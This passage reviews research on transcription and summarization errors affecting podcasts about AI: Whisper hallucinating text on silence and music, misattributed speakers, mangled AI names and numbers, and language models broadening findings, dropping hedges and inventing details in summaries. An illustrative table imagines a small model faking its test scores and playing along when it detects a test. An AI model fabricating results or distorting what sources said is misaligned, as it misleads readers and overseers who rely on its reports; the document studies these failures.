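Silence, music and noise cause a different kind of error, hallucinated text. Whisper has no separate speech detector. The part of the model that writes the transcript also estimates the probability that nobody is talking, as Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) explain in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*. By default, the software discards the text for a stretch of audio only if this probability is high and the model's confidence in the words is low. Hallucinated text often gets through because the model's confidence can be high even for words that have no basis in the audio.

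The likely cause is the training data. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and accompanying text that nobody had checked by hand. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that some silent or noisy stretches probably came with unrelated text, so the model learned to write something even when there was nothing to transcribe.

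The hallucinated phrases support this explanation. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips without speech, including animal sounds, city noise and silence. It produced text for 40.3% of them. A quarter of these outputs were "thank you", and another tenth were "thanks for watching". Some were subtitle credits, such as "subtitles by the amara org community". Amara is a site where volunteers subtitle videos.

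The phrases can appear in transcripts of recordings unrelated to online video. The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* gives an example from a 2011 Amharic news broadcast on Ethiopian television. For most of a twenty-minute stretch, the transcript from Whisper's first large model repeated an English request to subscribe to "my channel". The third large model's transcript still included thanks for watching.

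How often Whisper hallucinates during a gap in speech depends heavily on the gap's length. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 non-speech clips to fixed lengths, Whisper hallucinated on 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the thirty-second versions.

They then took 80 short recordings of speech that Whisper had transcribed perfectly and added other sounds before or after the words. One second of added sound caused detectable hallucinations in 0.3% of cases, and thirty seconds caused them in 44.5%. Most of these were loops, in which the software repeats a phrase over and over. A long stretch of theme music is therefore much more likely to cause hallucinations than an ordinary pause between sentences.

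Loops can push the WER above 100%, because the software can add more words than the speaker said. In a final test with new background sounds, Whisper's WER was 104.8%. It fell to 8.0% when a separate program first removed the parts without speech, and to 6.5% when the researchers also deleted loops and common stock phrases from the output.

Published hallucination rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Three groups ran Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short clips of city noise. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest rate.

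| Study | What counts as a hallucination | Share of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Any output at all | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Clips that pass Whisper's check on both no-speech probability and confidence | 95.98% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Text that remains after a check on no-speech probability alone | 76.08% |

The most alarming figure is less serious than it looks, because Whisper wrote only the word "so" for 55.2% of the clips and more than five tokens for 8.5%. A stray "so" in a podcast transcript does no damage, though an invented sentence might.

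The rate also depends on the type of sound and software. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found rates of 44.25% on a set of environmental sounds and 21.35% on another mixed collection. When they removed non-speech audio first, the average over their three sets fell from 47% to about 5%. Wang and colleagues tested Conformer-CTC, a recogniser with a different design, and it produced text for only 13.52% of the city noise clips.

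All these tests used audio without speech, so their results don't apply directly to an interview. The best-known figure for speech comes from *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, it found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions. In 38% of those cases the invented text was harmful, for example because it described violence or made false associations. Invented text was more common for people with aphasia, a language disorder, especially when their speech had long pauses. Whisper has changed since then, but the study still shows that the rate is much lower when someone is talking.

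The closest evidence for podcasts comes from Litterer and colleagues, who built the SPoRC corpus. They concluded that hallucination was largely not a problem in their transcripts. They checked more than a hundred segments by hand and found invented text in only one. Its time stamps ran past the end of the audio, so a program could easily have removed it.

This is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on what counts as a hallucination. The team had noticed that Whisper sometimes repeated phrases many times, especially during silence or music or when speakers switched language. They removed every episode in which a single four-word sequence made up more than 5% of the episode's four-word sequences, which was about 11% of the data. Barański and colleagues would call those repetitions hallucinations.

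A sample of a hundred segments is also small, so one case is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. SPoRC's result therefore fits with the 1% from *Careless Whisper*, and it suggests that invented sentences are rare in podcast transcripts once someone has removed the loops. Transcripts that a crawler copies from podcast websites may still contain them.

### Who said it?

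WER doesn't measure whether a transcript attributes the words to the right person. If software transcribed every word of an interview correctly but swapped the host and the guest throughout, the WER would be zero.

Working out who speaks when is a separate task called diarization. Litterer and colleagues used a program called pyannote for this on 370,000 of their episodes. After a manual review, they judged that it detected changes of speaker accurately but assigned some short stretches to speakers who didn't exist. They therefore removed every speaker with less than 5% of the speaking time, which also removed some adverts. In an hour-long episode, though, this rule would remove a real person who spoke for less than about three minutes, such as a listener with a question.

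Conversations are harder to transcribe when people talk over each other. When two voices overlapped, the team assigned the words to whoever had already been speaking. So if the host objects "but it didn't" while the guest is still talking, the objection becomes part of the guest's answer in the transcript.

Diarization only produces labels such as "speaker 1", so the team also had to find names. They trained a model to read the episode description and the start of the transcript and classify each full name as a host, a guest or neither. It was right 88% of the time on a test set. It mistakenly listed the actor Ryan Reynolds as a host because he appeared in a common podcast advert. It found no host or guest in about half of the 1.1 million episodes.

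One method matched a host's name to the first voice that said it. This works when an episode begins with "I'm your host" and a name, but many shows open with a clip from later in the conversation. If the guest says the host's name in that clip, the method labels the guest's voice as the host's, and the transcript attributes all of the guest's answers to the host.

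## Which AI names and terms are transcribed wrongly?

Speech recognition software makes the most mistakes on words that were rare or missing in its training data. Conversations about AI contain many such words, including the names of new models, datasets, methods and researchers. In one test on English YouTube videos, a version of Whisper got about 48% of rare words wrong, compared with 5% of all other words. Some of these errors are obvious misspellings, while others replace a name with an ordinary word or with somebody else's name.

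### Why new words fail

In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) ran three open ASR systems on recordings of people reading aloud and sorted the words by how common they are in English. The table shows the share of words that one system, OWSM v3.1, missed. LibriSpeech is a collection of audiobooks, and FLEURS consists of short sentences with more names and numbers.

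| Occurrences per million words of English | Missed in LibriSpeech | Missed in FLEURS |
|---|---|---|
| More than about 30 | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| 3 to 30 | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 to 3 | 8.9% | 27.0% |
| Less than 0.3 | 32.9% | 66.7% |

A recent Whisper model missed almost as many of the rarest audiobook words (31.8%). Some of the misses are trivial, such as "himself" for the dialect word "hisself". Poor audio doesn't explain most of the misses. For 54% of the LibriSpeech words that OWSM missed, at least one of the other systems transcribed the word correctly from the same recording.

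The software more likely makes these errors because it has little evidence of how rare words sound or how probable they are. *OWSM-Biasing* (2025) reports that 90% of the different words in its training data occurred fewer than 100 times, and that the standard system did worst on words that occurred fewer than 50 times.

Older speech recognition systems could only write words from a fixed list, as *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) explains. Newer ones assemble words from short strings of letters, so they can in principle spell a name that was not in their training data, but they often get it wrong.

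AI researchers and companies coin names faster than developers retrain their ASR systems. OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, so the first version's training data can't have included anyone saying "ChatGPT". The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* also notes that names and special terms change faster than any fixed training set.

### Why the error rate hides this

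The YouTube figures come from Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*. They tested Whisper large-v2 on 48 hours of English speech and counted a word as rare if it occurred at least four times but in only one video. A new method's name might be distributed like this in the week it comes out. Whisper's error rate was 48.1% on the rare words and 4.95% on the rest, but its overall WER was only 5.8%, because rare words made up about 2% of the text:

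2% × 48.1% + 98% × 4.95% ≈ 5.8%

Even if Whisper had got every rare word wrong, the WER would have been only about 6.8%.

The gap is sometimes narrower. On company earnings calls, the error rate was 18.7% for the words Huber and Waibel counted as rare (personal names, acronyms, products and organisations) and 12.7% for all other words.

Familiar names seem to cause less trouble. *Beyond Word Error Rate* tested eleven systems on dictated messages that mention people such as "Maria" and apps such as Notion. Only Deepgram's system did clearly worse on names than on other words, with 81.4% correct compared with 91.1%. Names were 183 of the 10,776 words, so this gap added only about 0.2 points to Deepgram's WER. All the messages came from one speaker, and the researchers didn't count acronyms as names, so the test is weak evidence about how well systems transcribe a term like "RLHF".

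Transcription systems can also leave out technical terms. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-GER*, tested Whisper large-v3 on about 120 hours of English recordings from twelve fields. Whisper's error rate on technical terms was 14.7%, and 43% of those errors were omissions. Readers can sometimes work out the correct term from a wrong one, but an omission may leave no sign of an error.

### Tests on AI terms

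Entity recall, the share of spoken names and technical terms that appear correctly in a transcript, is a more direct measure than WER. The Qwen-Audio report gives this figure for AI terms. Alibaba compared its new system with ByteDance's Doubao-ASR and with Fun-ASR-Flash, from Alibaba's previous series. It ran each system with and without a list of important terms that might come up in the recording.

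| Type of term | Doubao-ASR, without → with list | Fun-ASR-Flash, without → with list | Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR, without → with list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI entities | 44% → 65% | 80% → 91% | 88% → 99% |
| Person names | 32% → 83% | 37% → 95% | 62% → 99% |
| Trending buzzwords | 48% → 92% | 43% → 83% | 63% → 99% |
| Brand names | 44% → 58% | 80% → 96% | 84% → 98% |
| Product names | 68% → 79% | 74% → 90% | 73% → 99% |

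These results are for terms the developers classed as high priority. Without a list, even the best system got about one in eight AI terms and more than a third of person names wrong. If the same were true of podcasts, a transcript would often get the inventor's name wrong even when it named the method correctly.

The Alibaba team ran these tests on its own internal recordings, so nobody else can check them. The report also doesn't state the language of the speech. All three systems come from Chinese companies, and the report's example errors are mostly in Mandarin mixed with English terms, so the percentages may not apply to English podcasts.

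Training may partly explain why the new system did better on AI terms than on people's names. The developers collected important terms from AI and several other fields, had a language model write sentences containing them, and turned most of the sentences into synthetic speech for training. They have to repeat this process as new terms appear.

The figures with a list are probably too optimistic for anyone transcribing podcasts in bulk, who would first have to find out which terms each episode contains. A general list of AI terms would be long, and long lists can confuse some systems. Huber and Waibel tested Qwen3-ASR, an earlier Alibaba model, on their YouTube recordings with several lists:

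| List supplied to Qwen3-ASR | Error rate on rare words |
|---|---|
| None | 56.8% |
| Only the rare words actually spoken | 24.5% |
| The same words plus 10 others | 20.8% |
| The same words plus 250 others | 48.3% |

Adding 250 irrelevant words to the list removed most of the benefit. The effect of extra words depends on the design, though. The researchers also gave Whisper a separate component for word lists, and with that component the error rate on rare words was 5.7% with the exact list and 6.7% with the 250 extra words.

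A commenter on the linguistics blog Language Log suggested giving transcription software any names that appear in a programme's description. For podcasts, this short list would cover most guests, but probably not every model and paper they discuss.

### Which words suffer in a meeting

In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) studied transcription errors in workplace meetings. The researchers work at Otter.ai, which sells meeting transcription software. They had Claude write dialogue for meetings at invented companies, then turned it into 570 hours of synthetic speech.

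They then sorted the errors of an OpenAI transcription system into six classes: names, numbers and dates, technical terms, fillers such as "um", small grammatical words, and other ordinary words. Names, numbers and technical terms accounted for roughly two-thirds of the errors. But in the casual conversations that Harrington and colleagues studied, the most common errors were in pronouns. An AI podcast probably falls between the two, since it combines the small talk of a conversation with the jargon of a meeting.

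The researchers also used 238 of the meetings to test the OpenAI system and one based on Google's Gemini. The last two columns show the share of numbers and technical terms that each system transcribed correctly.

| System | WER | Numbers and dates | Technical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, audio only | 16.2% | 68% | 68% |
| OpenAI, with company documents and earlier meetings | 14.4% | 88% | 78% |
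| Gemini, audio only | 9.9% | 96% | 81% |
| Gemini, with company documents and earlier meetings | 9.5% | 98% | 84% |

The extra material, which included emails, slides and staff lists, reduced the OpenAI system's WER by less than two points but raised the share of correct numbers by twenty points. Gemini handled numbers well from the start but still missed almost one technical term in five. Many of the terms belong to fictional companies, so no ASR system could have learned them in training. ASR systems also can't have learned an AI model's name in training when the model has just been released that day.

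### Three kinds of wrong name

Nobody seems to have systematically collected garbled terms from AI podcasts, but researchers have published examples from similar recordings. In *Attend to what I say*, K M and Jawahar (2026) transcribed parts of 14 talks from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. They used WhisperX, a tool based on Whisper, and its word error rate was only about 3%.

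Language Log's *Name-transcription slop* (2025) lists errors in YouTube's automatic transcript of an episode of the radio programme *On the Media* about deepfakes, data centres and AI slop. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) tests systems that translate English speech into Chinese as people talk. The table combines examples from these three sources with some from the Qwen-Audio report.

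| Kind of error | Spoken | Transcribed | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | METS-CoV | MassCov | Machine learning talk |
| Misspelling | Peilin Zhou | Pei Leng Zhou | Machine learning talk |
| Misspelling | softmax | softmap | Mandarin speech with English terms |
| Misspelling | Jennifer Munson | Jennifer Mnson | Radio programme about AI |
| Another real word | TuSimple | to simple | Machine learning talk |
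| Another real word | unigram | unique | Mandarin speech with English terms |
| Another real word | debug | 第八个 ("the eighth") | Mandarin speech with English terms |
| Another real word | raw computing power | real computing power | Speech about computing |
| Another real name | Candice Wang | Candace Wong | Radio programme about AI |
| Another real name | Rebecca Clark-Callendar | Rebecca Clark | Radio programme about AI |

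**Misspellings** usually leave the rest of the sentence understandable. A reader of "We released MassCov data set" can still tell that the speaker released a dataset, and someone who knows the field may work out which one. But a search for METS-CoV won't find the talk. The least plausible spellings are the least likely to mislead, because readers can see that a surname like "Mnson" is an error.

Acronyms are harder to recover because the letters have no meaning of their own. In one Qwen-Audio example, a speaker had repeatedly used TCC as the name of a metric, but the system wrote "our GGC will be". Only someone who had read the earlier part of the session could tell that GGC should be TCC.

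Some names and terms are replaced by **other real words**. Sometimes the result is ungrammatical, as in "the well-known to simple data set", which makes the error easy to notice. But other errors leave a grammatical sentence. A unigram is a single word or token treated on its own, and when "unigram" is transcribed as "unique", the speaker's definition becomes "we call it unique" and the term being introduced is lost.

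"Real computing power" is also easy to believe. The speaker contrasted technical skills with "raw computing power", but one system transcribed "raw" as "real" and another as "rule". Both then translated the wrong word into Chinese, where it no longer sounds like "raw", so a Chinese reader would have little chance of working out the original.

This kind of error can change the subject completely. One of the recordings that Zhu and colleagues used was a talk about medical devices. In the transcript, "stethoscopes" became "death certificates", so it said that doctors won't be walking around with death certificates. Language Log's *Robotic anaerobic Rodak erotic rotisserie* describes a similar case from a linguistics podcast. The speakers were discussing whether people are "rhotic", meaning that they pronounce the "r" in phrases like "fourth floor". The software wrote "erotic", "Rodak" and "rotisserie"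 in different places, and turned the linguist Bill Labov into "Bill above". According to the post, such transcripts often get everything right except what the passage is about.

**Another real name** in place of the correct one is the hardest error to notice, because the sentence remains grammatical and plausible. Candace Wong and Rebecca Clark could easily be real people, and nothing in the transcript suggests that they didn't work on the programme.

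In one of the machine learning talks, the sentence about TuSimple begins with another dataset, which its creators spell TuLane. The machine transcript has "Tulane", the name of a university in New Orleans, which is a borderline case. The reference transcript used to check it has the same spelling, so it doesn't count as an error in the WER.

The OSynth meetings contain clearer examples, although their companies and staff are invented. The OpenAI system turned a chip supplier called Sonitec into "Sony Tech", which suggests a large real company. It also assigned one of Devon Ashby's tasks to "Bevan", and in a meeting two days later it called Ashby "Devin".

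AI product names are especially prone to this kind of confusion because so many differ by a single character. Two systems in the dictation study, for instance, are called Universal-3.5 Pro and Universal-3.6 Pro. A podcast transcript with one wrong digit would attribute a result to the wrong product. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and published examples probably understate it, since readers have no reason to check a sentence that looks correct.

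### Numbers and benchmark scores

Numbers are often harder to identify from context than technical terms are. The sentence "the model scored fifteen percent" makes just as much sense with "fifty", so if the audio is unclear, neither the software nor a later reader can tell from the sentence which number was said.

Names that contain numbers are even harder to transcribe. In the OSynth meetings, the OpenAI system transcribed "pacs.008", a type of payment message, as "PAX eight" and shortened the part number SN7142 to "SN714". Names of AI models often mix letters, digits and points in the same way.

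Some transcription errors change how a number is written but not what it means. In the dictation study, Qwen3-ASR spelled out 68% of the numbers that should have been in digits, writing "seven" for "7", for example. Two AssemblyAI systems did the opposite, changing more than 40% of number words into digits. A program that searches for benchmark scores in digits would miss those written as words.

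None of these studies reports a separate error rate for benchmark scores. The closest real example comes from one of the machine learning talks, where the speaker said that 45 unique blocks gave "more than 91.000 models", meaning 91 thousand. WhisperX got the number right but wrote "release blocks" for "unique blocks". K M and Jawahar then had a small language model correct the transcript using the text on the slide. It restored "unique" but changed the number to 91.125. The exact total is probably 91,125 (45 × 45 × 45), which would make "more than" wrong in the corrected transcript.

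## What do summarizers change?

When language models summarize research, they tend to make the findings sound broader and often more certain, even when the source text contains no errors. Most of the evidence comes from summaries of scientific papers, with a smaller amount from summaries of meetings and videos.

### Seven distortions

Suppose the researcher in the invented interview was testing whether one small language model would report its own test scores truthfully. The table shows how a machine summary might distort what she and the host said.

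| Distortion | In the recording | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | "Lowering the temperature might have helped." | Lowering the temperature helped. |
| Widened result | "Our small model made up its score in 12 of 100 runs." | Language models make up their scores. |
| Past turned into present | "The model ignored the warning." | The model ignores the warning. |
| Speculation turned into fact | "If it knew this was a test, it might play along." | The model knows when it is in a test and plays along. |
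| Wrong speaker | Host: "So it's lying to you." | The researcher says the model is lying. |
| Lost negation | "We found no sign of planning." | The team found signs of planning. |
| Invented detail | "We ran it a bunch of times." | The team ran the test 50 times. |

A reader who hasn't heard the interview would have little reason to doubt any of these summaries. A single summary can also easily combine these distortions. For example, "Language models lie about their test scores" generalizes the result, puts it in the present tense and uses the host's word "lie".

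### Broader findings

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examines how often models state results more broadly than the original text does, using 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without giving a quantity, stated a finding in the present tense, or made a recommendation. They checked whether the original text had drawn such a conclusion too.

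The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and of their summaries, contained at least one broad conclusion. For the last column, the model was also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
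| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

With a plain request, every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least doubled the number of broad conclusions. Asking for accuracy made most models worse, and nobody knows why. The models rarely narrowed a conclusion. ChatGPT-4o, for example, broadened 48 of the abstracts and narrowed three.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But the difference was nearly significant for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (p = 0.064), whose summaries contained twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts.

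The test is strict and counts some mild changes. DeepSeek's summary of a study on weight-loss surgery and cancer changed "was associated" to "is associated" and otherwise stayed close to the abstract. Other changes are more serious. One abstract reported that two specific weekly doses of a diabetes drug controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option.

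When GPT-4 Turbo summarized 200 abstracts, it turned a limited finding into a general statement 51 times and a past-tense finding into a present-tense one 41 times, but it turned a description into a recommendation only five times.

Changing the past tense to the present probably does more harm in a summary about AI than in one about surgery. The human body will respond to an operation next year much as it did last year, but by then a developer may have replaced the model that the guest tested. "The model ignored the warning" would still be true, but a summary that changed "ignored" to "ignores" might not be.

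One possible cause is how language models interpret general statements. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how the public, scientists and two leading models interpret them. The models took the statements more broadly than the original authors may have intended, which could lead the models to write overly broad summaries.

Research findings are sometimes stated too broadly before they reach a summarizer. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined the abstracts of papers that evaluate AI systems and estimated that 52.5% generalise from the models tested to AI as a whole. If a podcast guest repeats such an abstract, even a faithful summary of the episode will be too broad.

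### Lost uncertainty

Newer models still change how certain a finding sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 397 one-sentence scientific findings and asked for a version of each suitable for *The New York Times*. They then had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge which of the two sentences sounded more certain, without telling it which was the original. On a sample of pairs, its judgments matched the average human judgment more closely than a typical individual's did.

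| Model | Certainty changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Models differ in whether they make findings sound more or less certain. Gemini raised certainty far more often than it lowered it, while GPT-5.4 did the opposite. Asking for newspaper style also encourages stronger wording, and some of the smaller models in the study used verbs such as "discovered". But even when the researchers only asked for a paraphrase, the five models they tested changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the findings.

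In a further test, closer to what a podcast summarizer does, Belem and colleagues gave the same five models 500 whole abstracts for tasks that included summarizing, and compared each claim in the output with its counterpart in the source. The models changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims, and raised it between 3 and 11 times as often as they lowered it. The researchers treat these figures as preliminary because they haven't checked this version of the method against human judgments.

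Most of the models in that test were small or cheap, and a site that summarizes thousands of episodes has a reason to use them. The same models changed the certainty of only 2 to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports, but talk about AI experiments is probably more like the scientific abstracts, since it mostly consists of general claims.

Telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty reduced the share of newspaper-style rewrites with altered certainty from 64.3% to 41.9%. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, which removed most of the bias but left many individual errors.

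Lowering the summarizer's temperature may not help. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with 0.7, but Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero led to more changes in certainty, mostly increases. The studies used different models and measured different things, so both could be right.

The sources are also becoming less cautious. According to *SciZoom* (2026), words such as "may" and "suggest" have become 22.8% less frequent in machine learning abstracts since researchers began to use language models. Models may be removing hedges when they help write papers, though other changes in the field could also explain the drop.

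### Hesitation in videos

When people talk, they hedge with phrases like "kind of" and "I wonder", which a summarizer can easily treat as filler. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) compares transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health with their summaries. Conversational hedges fell from about 5% of the words in the transcripts to under 1% in the summaries. Formal hedges, such as "in some cases", became slightly more common, as did technical and institutional terms.

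The researchers classed 64 of the videos as false or misleading and 10 as medically sound, then asked a language model to classify each video from its title, description and a version of its transcript.

| Version of the transcript | Misleading videos accepted as real (of 64) | Sound videos accepted as real (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1 | 4 |
| Health-related sentences in their original wording | 9 | 6 |
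| Summary | 32 | 8 |

When the model read summaries, it accepted half of the misleading videos as real, partly because summaries made it more willing to accept any video, including the sound ones. But the middle row suggests that rewriting does more damage than leaving things out. The program that selected health-related sentences missed 77% of them in a check of eight videos, yet the model caught most of the misleading videos.

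The summarizer was a small model from 2024, and one person labelled all the videos, so the exact numbers may not apply to current software. But a similar effect in summaries of podcasts about AI would be a problem. When a guest says "I wonder if it's, kind of, planning", listeners can hear that it's a guess. A summary that mentions "the model's planning capabilities" omits both the hedging words and the tone of voice.

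### Speakers and invented details

Meetings, like podcasts, involve several people talking without a full script. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tested how faithfully AI assistants answer questions about the transcripts of 20 meetings. A program searched for the kinds of question that were difficult for the assistants, then asked more questions of those kinds. GPT-5.2-chat gave an unfaithful or incomplete answer to 5.2% of the questions, GPT-4.1 to 10.1% and GPT-4.1 mini to 15.3%.

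The researchers sorted the failures into eight categories. The three largest were overconfident paraphrases (27.3% of failures), unjustified quantities (16.9%) and statements attributed to the wrong speaker (16.0%), all of which match distortions in the first table. The most capable model's distinctive failure was inventing action items, which are tasks supposedly assigned to someone in a meeting.

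These rates are for answers to deliberately difficult questions, so they don't show how often an ordinary summary goes wrong. When the program chose the type of question at random, it found fewer than half as many failures. GPT-5.2-chat failed more often on questions about informal product design meetings (7.0%) than on those about parliamentary sessions (3.4%), where people take turns. A chatty podcast with several hosts might be closer to the design meetings.

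Keeping track of names is even harder when the assistant starts from audio. Porada and colleagues checked whether each action item from their simulated meetings named the right person. The OpenAI system scored 48.5% with only the audio of one meeting, and 69.0% when it also had voice samples, staff lists and company documents. Those scores include partial credit for incomplete names. The Gemini system had to give the exact name, and its score rose from 6.9% to 63.0%. A podcast summarizer can often get the guest's name from the episode description, but it rarely has a sample of the guest's voice.

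*Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes attribution errors that begin in the transcript, when the software merges remarks by two people. The summarizer in that study also wrote descriptions so general that they hid the differences between speakers. If a host thinks the model is lying and the guest disagrees, a summary might mention only that they discussed whether models lie. The summary would be accurate, but the reader wouldn't learn that the guest rejected the idea.

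Presenting speculation as fact is an error that is easy to define but harder to count. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes this error in a checklist for evaluating summaries. A separate count would be especially useful for AI podcasts, where guests often discuss what a model might do if it had certain goals. The studies of papers provide little evidence about this error because papers contain fewer thought experiments than conversations do.

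Some of the evidence on invented details is encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested four models on questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 long answers with no invented or distorted statements. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, made such errors in seven answers. Zero errors in 75 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% (roughly 3 divided by 75). Models may also make more errors when summarizing an hour of talk, which is harder to follow than a well-organised paper.

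*On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026) studied the opposite conversion. It used language models to convert 1,520 documents into podcast scripts, then checked each turn of the conversation against the source. The same turn-by-turn check could work for summaries of real episodes.

### How transcript errors reach a summary

A summarizer can also pass on errors from a machine transcript. In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) tested how much this matters. They turned meeting transcripts into synthetic speech, added echo and office noise at several levels, and transcribed the audio with a small version of Whisper. Four language models then summarized the transcripts, and GPT-4o mini compared the summaries in pairs for overall quality.

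Each model's summaries became significantly worse than those based on a perfect transcript once the WER reached a certain level, which averaged about 20% and ranged from 7 to 30%. The best current transcription software usually stays below 20% on ordinary conversation, but it can exceed that with some speakers.

The models also answered questions about interviews and court cases. GPT-4o mini did better than Llama 3.1 when the transcripts had few errors, but worse when they had many. In a third task, the models labelled each utterance as a statement, a question or another type. Errors seemed to make little difference to this task, mainly because the models were bad at it even with perfect transcripts.

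The type of error matters as well as the number. The researchers corrected one type of word at a time and measured how much the output improved for the amount of correction:

effectiveness = relative gain in score / √(reduction in WER)

They averaged this over all the noise levels. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

| Words corrected | Summarizing meetings | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
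| Names | 0.499 | 0.311 |
| Nouns | 0.305 | 0.211 |
| Adjectives | 0.135 | 0.120 |
| Verbs | 0.073 | 0.090 |
| Adverbs | −0.023 | 0.071 |

Correcting names helped most in both tasks. Results were mostly similar for the other models, though Llama 3.1's summaries benefited more from corrected nouns. This is a problem for AI podcasts because speech recognition has particular trouble with names.

The results also show that transcripts with similar WERs can lead to summaries of very different quality. The researchers corrected all the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in transcripts with a WER of about 90%, which reduced it to about 40%. GPT-4o mini summarized these transcripts much better than uncorrected transcripts with a WER of 40%.

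Summaries of such transcripts may still be inaccurate despite the 20% tolerance, because the test measured overall quality, which a single reversed finding might hardly affect. If a summary repeats the wrong "didn't" from the transcript of the invented interview, even a careful comparison with the transcript wouldn't reveal the error.

This is probably the easiest way for a summary to gain or lose a negation. A summarizer can also make the mistake itself, but the studies described here don't give a separate rate for that. The experiment used synthetic speech and small models from 2024. Larger models might handle misspelled names better, though not a plausible but mistaken "didn't".

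### Silent repairs

A summarizer can also correct a transcription error. If "softmap" appears in a transcript as the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, a capable language model will probably write "softmax" in its summary. Such corrections may partly explain the noise tolerance that Shapira and colleagues found. But the models could also have produced the same result by leaving out the passages they couldn't understand.

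Some researchers deliberately use language models to repair transcripts. Wake and colleagues had a Gemini model correct wrong Japanese characters in their Whisper transcripts before the experiment began. Porada and colleagues had GPT-5.5 correct jargon. The OpenAI system could turn "PAX eight" back into "pacs.008" when it had the company's documents, but not from the audio alone. A podcast summarizer might get similar help from the show notes or a paper the guest discusses.

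Repairs don't always happen, however. "Two Pharynx" and "But I" survived on the summary page for the Christopher Summerfield interview.

Repairs can also go wrong, particularly with new terms. Suppose the guest has developed a method that really is called SoftMap. A summarizer that has never seen the name might "correct" it to softmax and credit her with a function that has been in use for decades. The same change would fix an error in one interview and create one in another, and the language model can't listen to the recording to tell which case it has. A wrong repair also removes the odd spelling that might have made a reader check the audio. Repairs can introduce errors even when a good source is available, as when a language model used a speaker's slide to restore the word "unique" but also changed a number.

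A summarizer can correct the speaker's mistakes as well as the transcription software's. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which defines types of error in summaries of conversations, counts it as an error when a summary uses outside knowledge to correct what a person said. If a guest gives the wrong year for a famous paper and the summary gives the right one, a model trained on the summary learns the correct year. But the summary no longer accurately reports what she said, which matters when it is used as evidence of what an AI researcher believed or predicted.

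### Compared with people

A good summary leaves out the filler and adverts in a raw transcript, brings together answers that were twenty minutes apart, and may correct some of the misspelled terms. An hour-long transcript may contain around a hundred hard-to-spot changes of meaning, and a 300-word summary has room to repeat only a few of them. But a summary consists mostly of the main claims, so any error in it is more likely to matter.

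*Not too long do read* (2025) found that very short summaries by language models can be harder to read than the abstracts they condense. Researchers write abstracts carefully, though, and a rambling conversation has much more room for improvement.

Peters and Chin-Yee provide the best comparison with human writers. They had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize 100 clinical studies that experts had already summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries did not contain significantly more broad conclusions than the original articles. The odds that a machine summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times those for an expert's summary.

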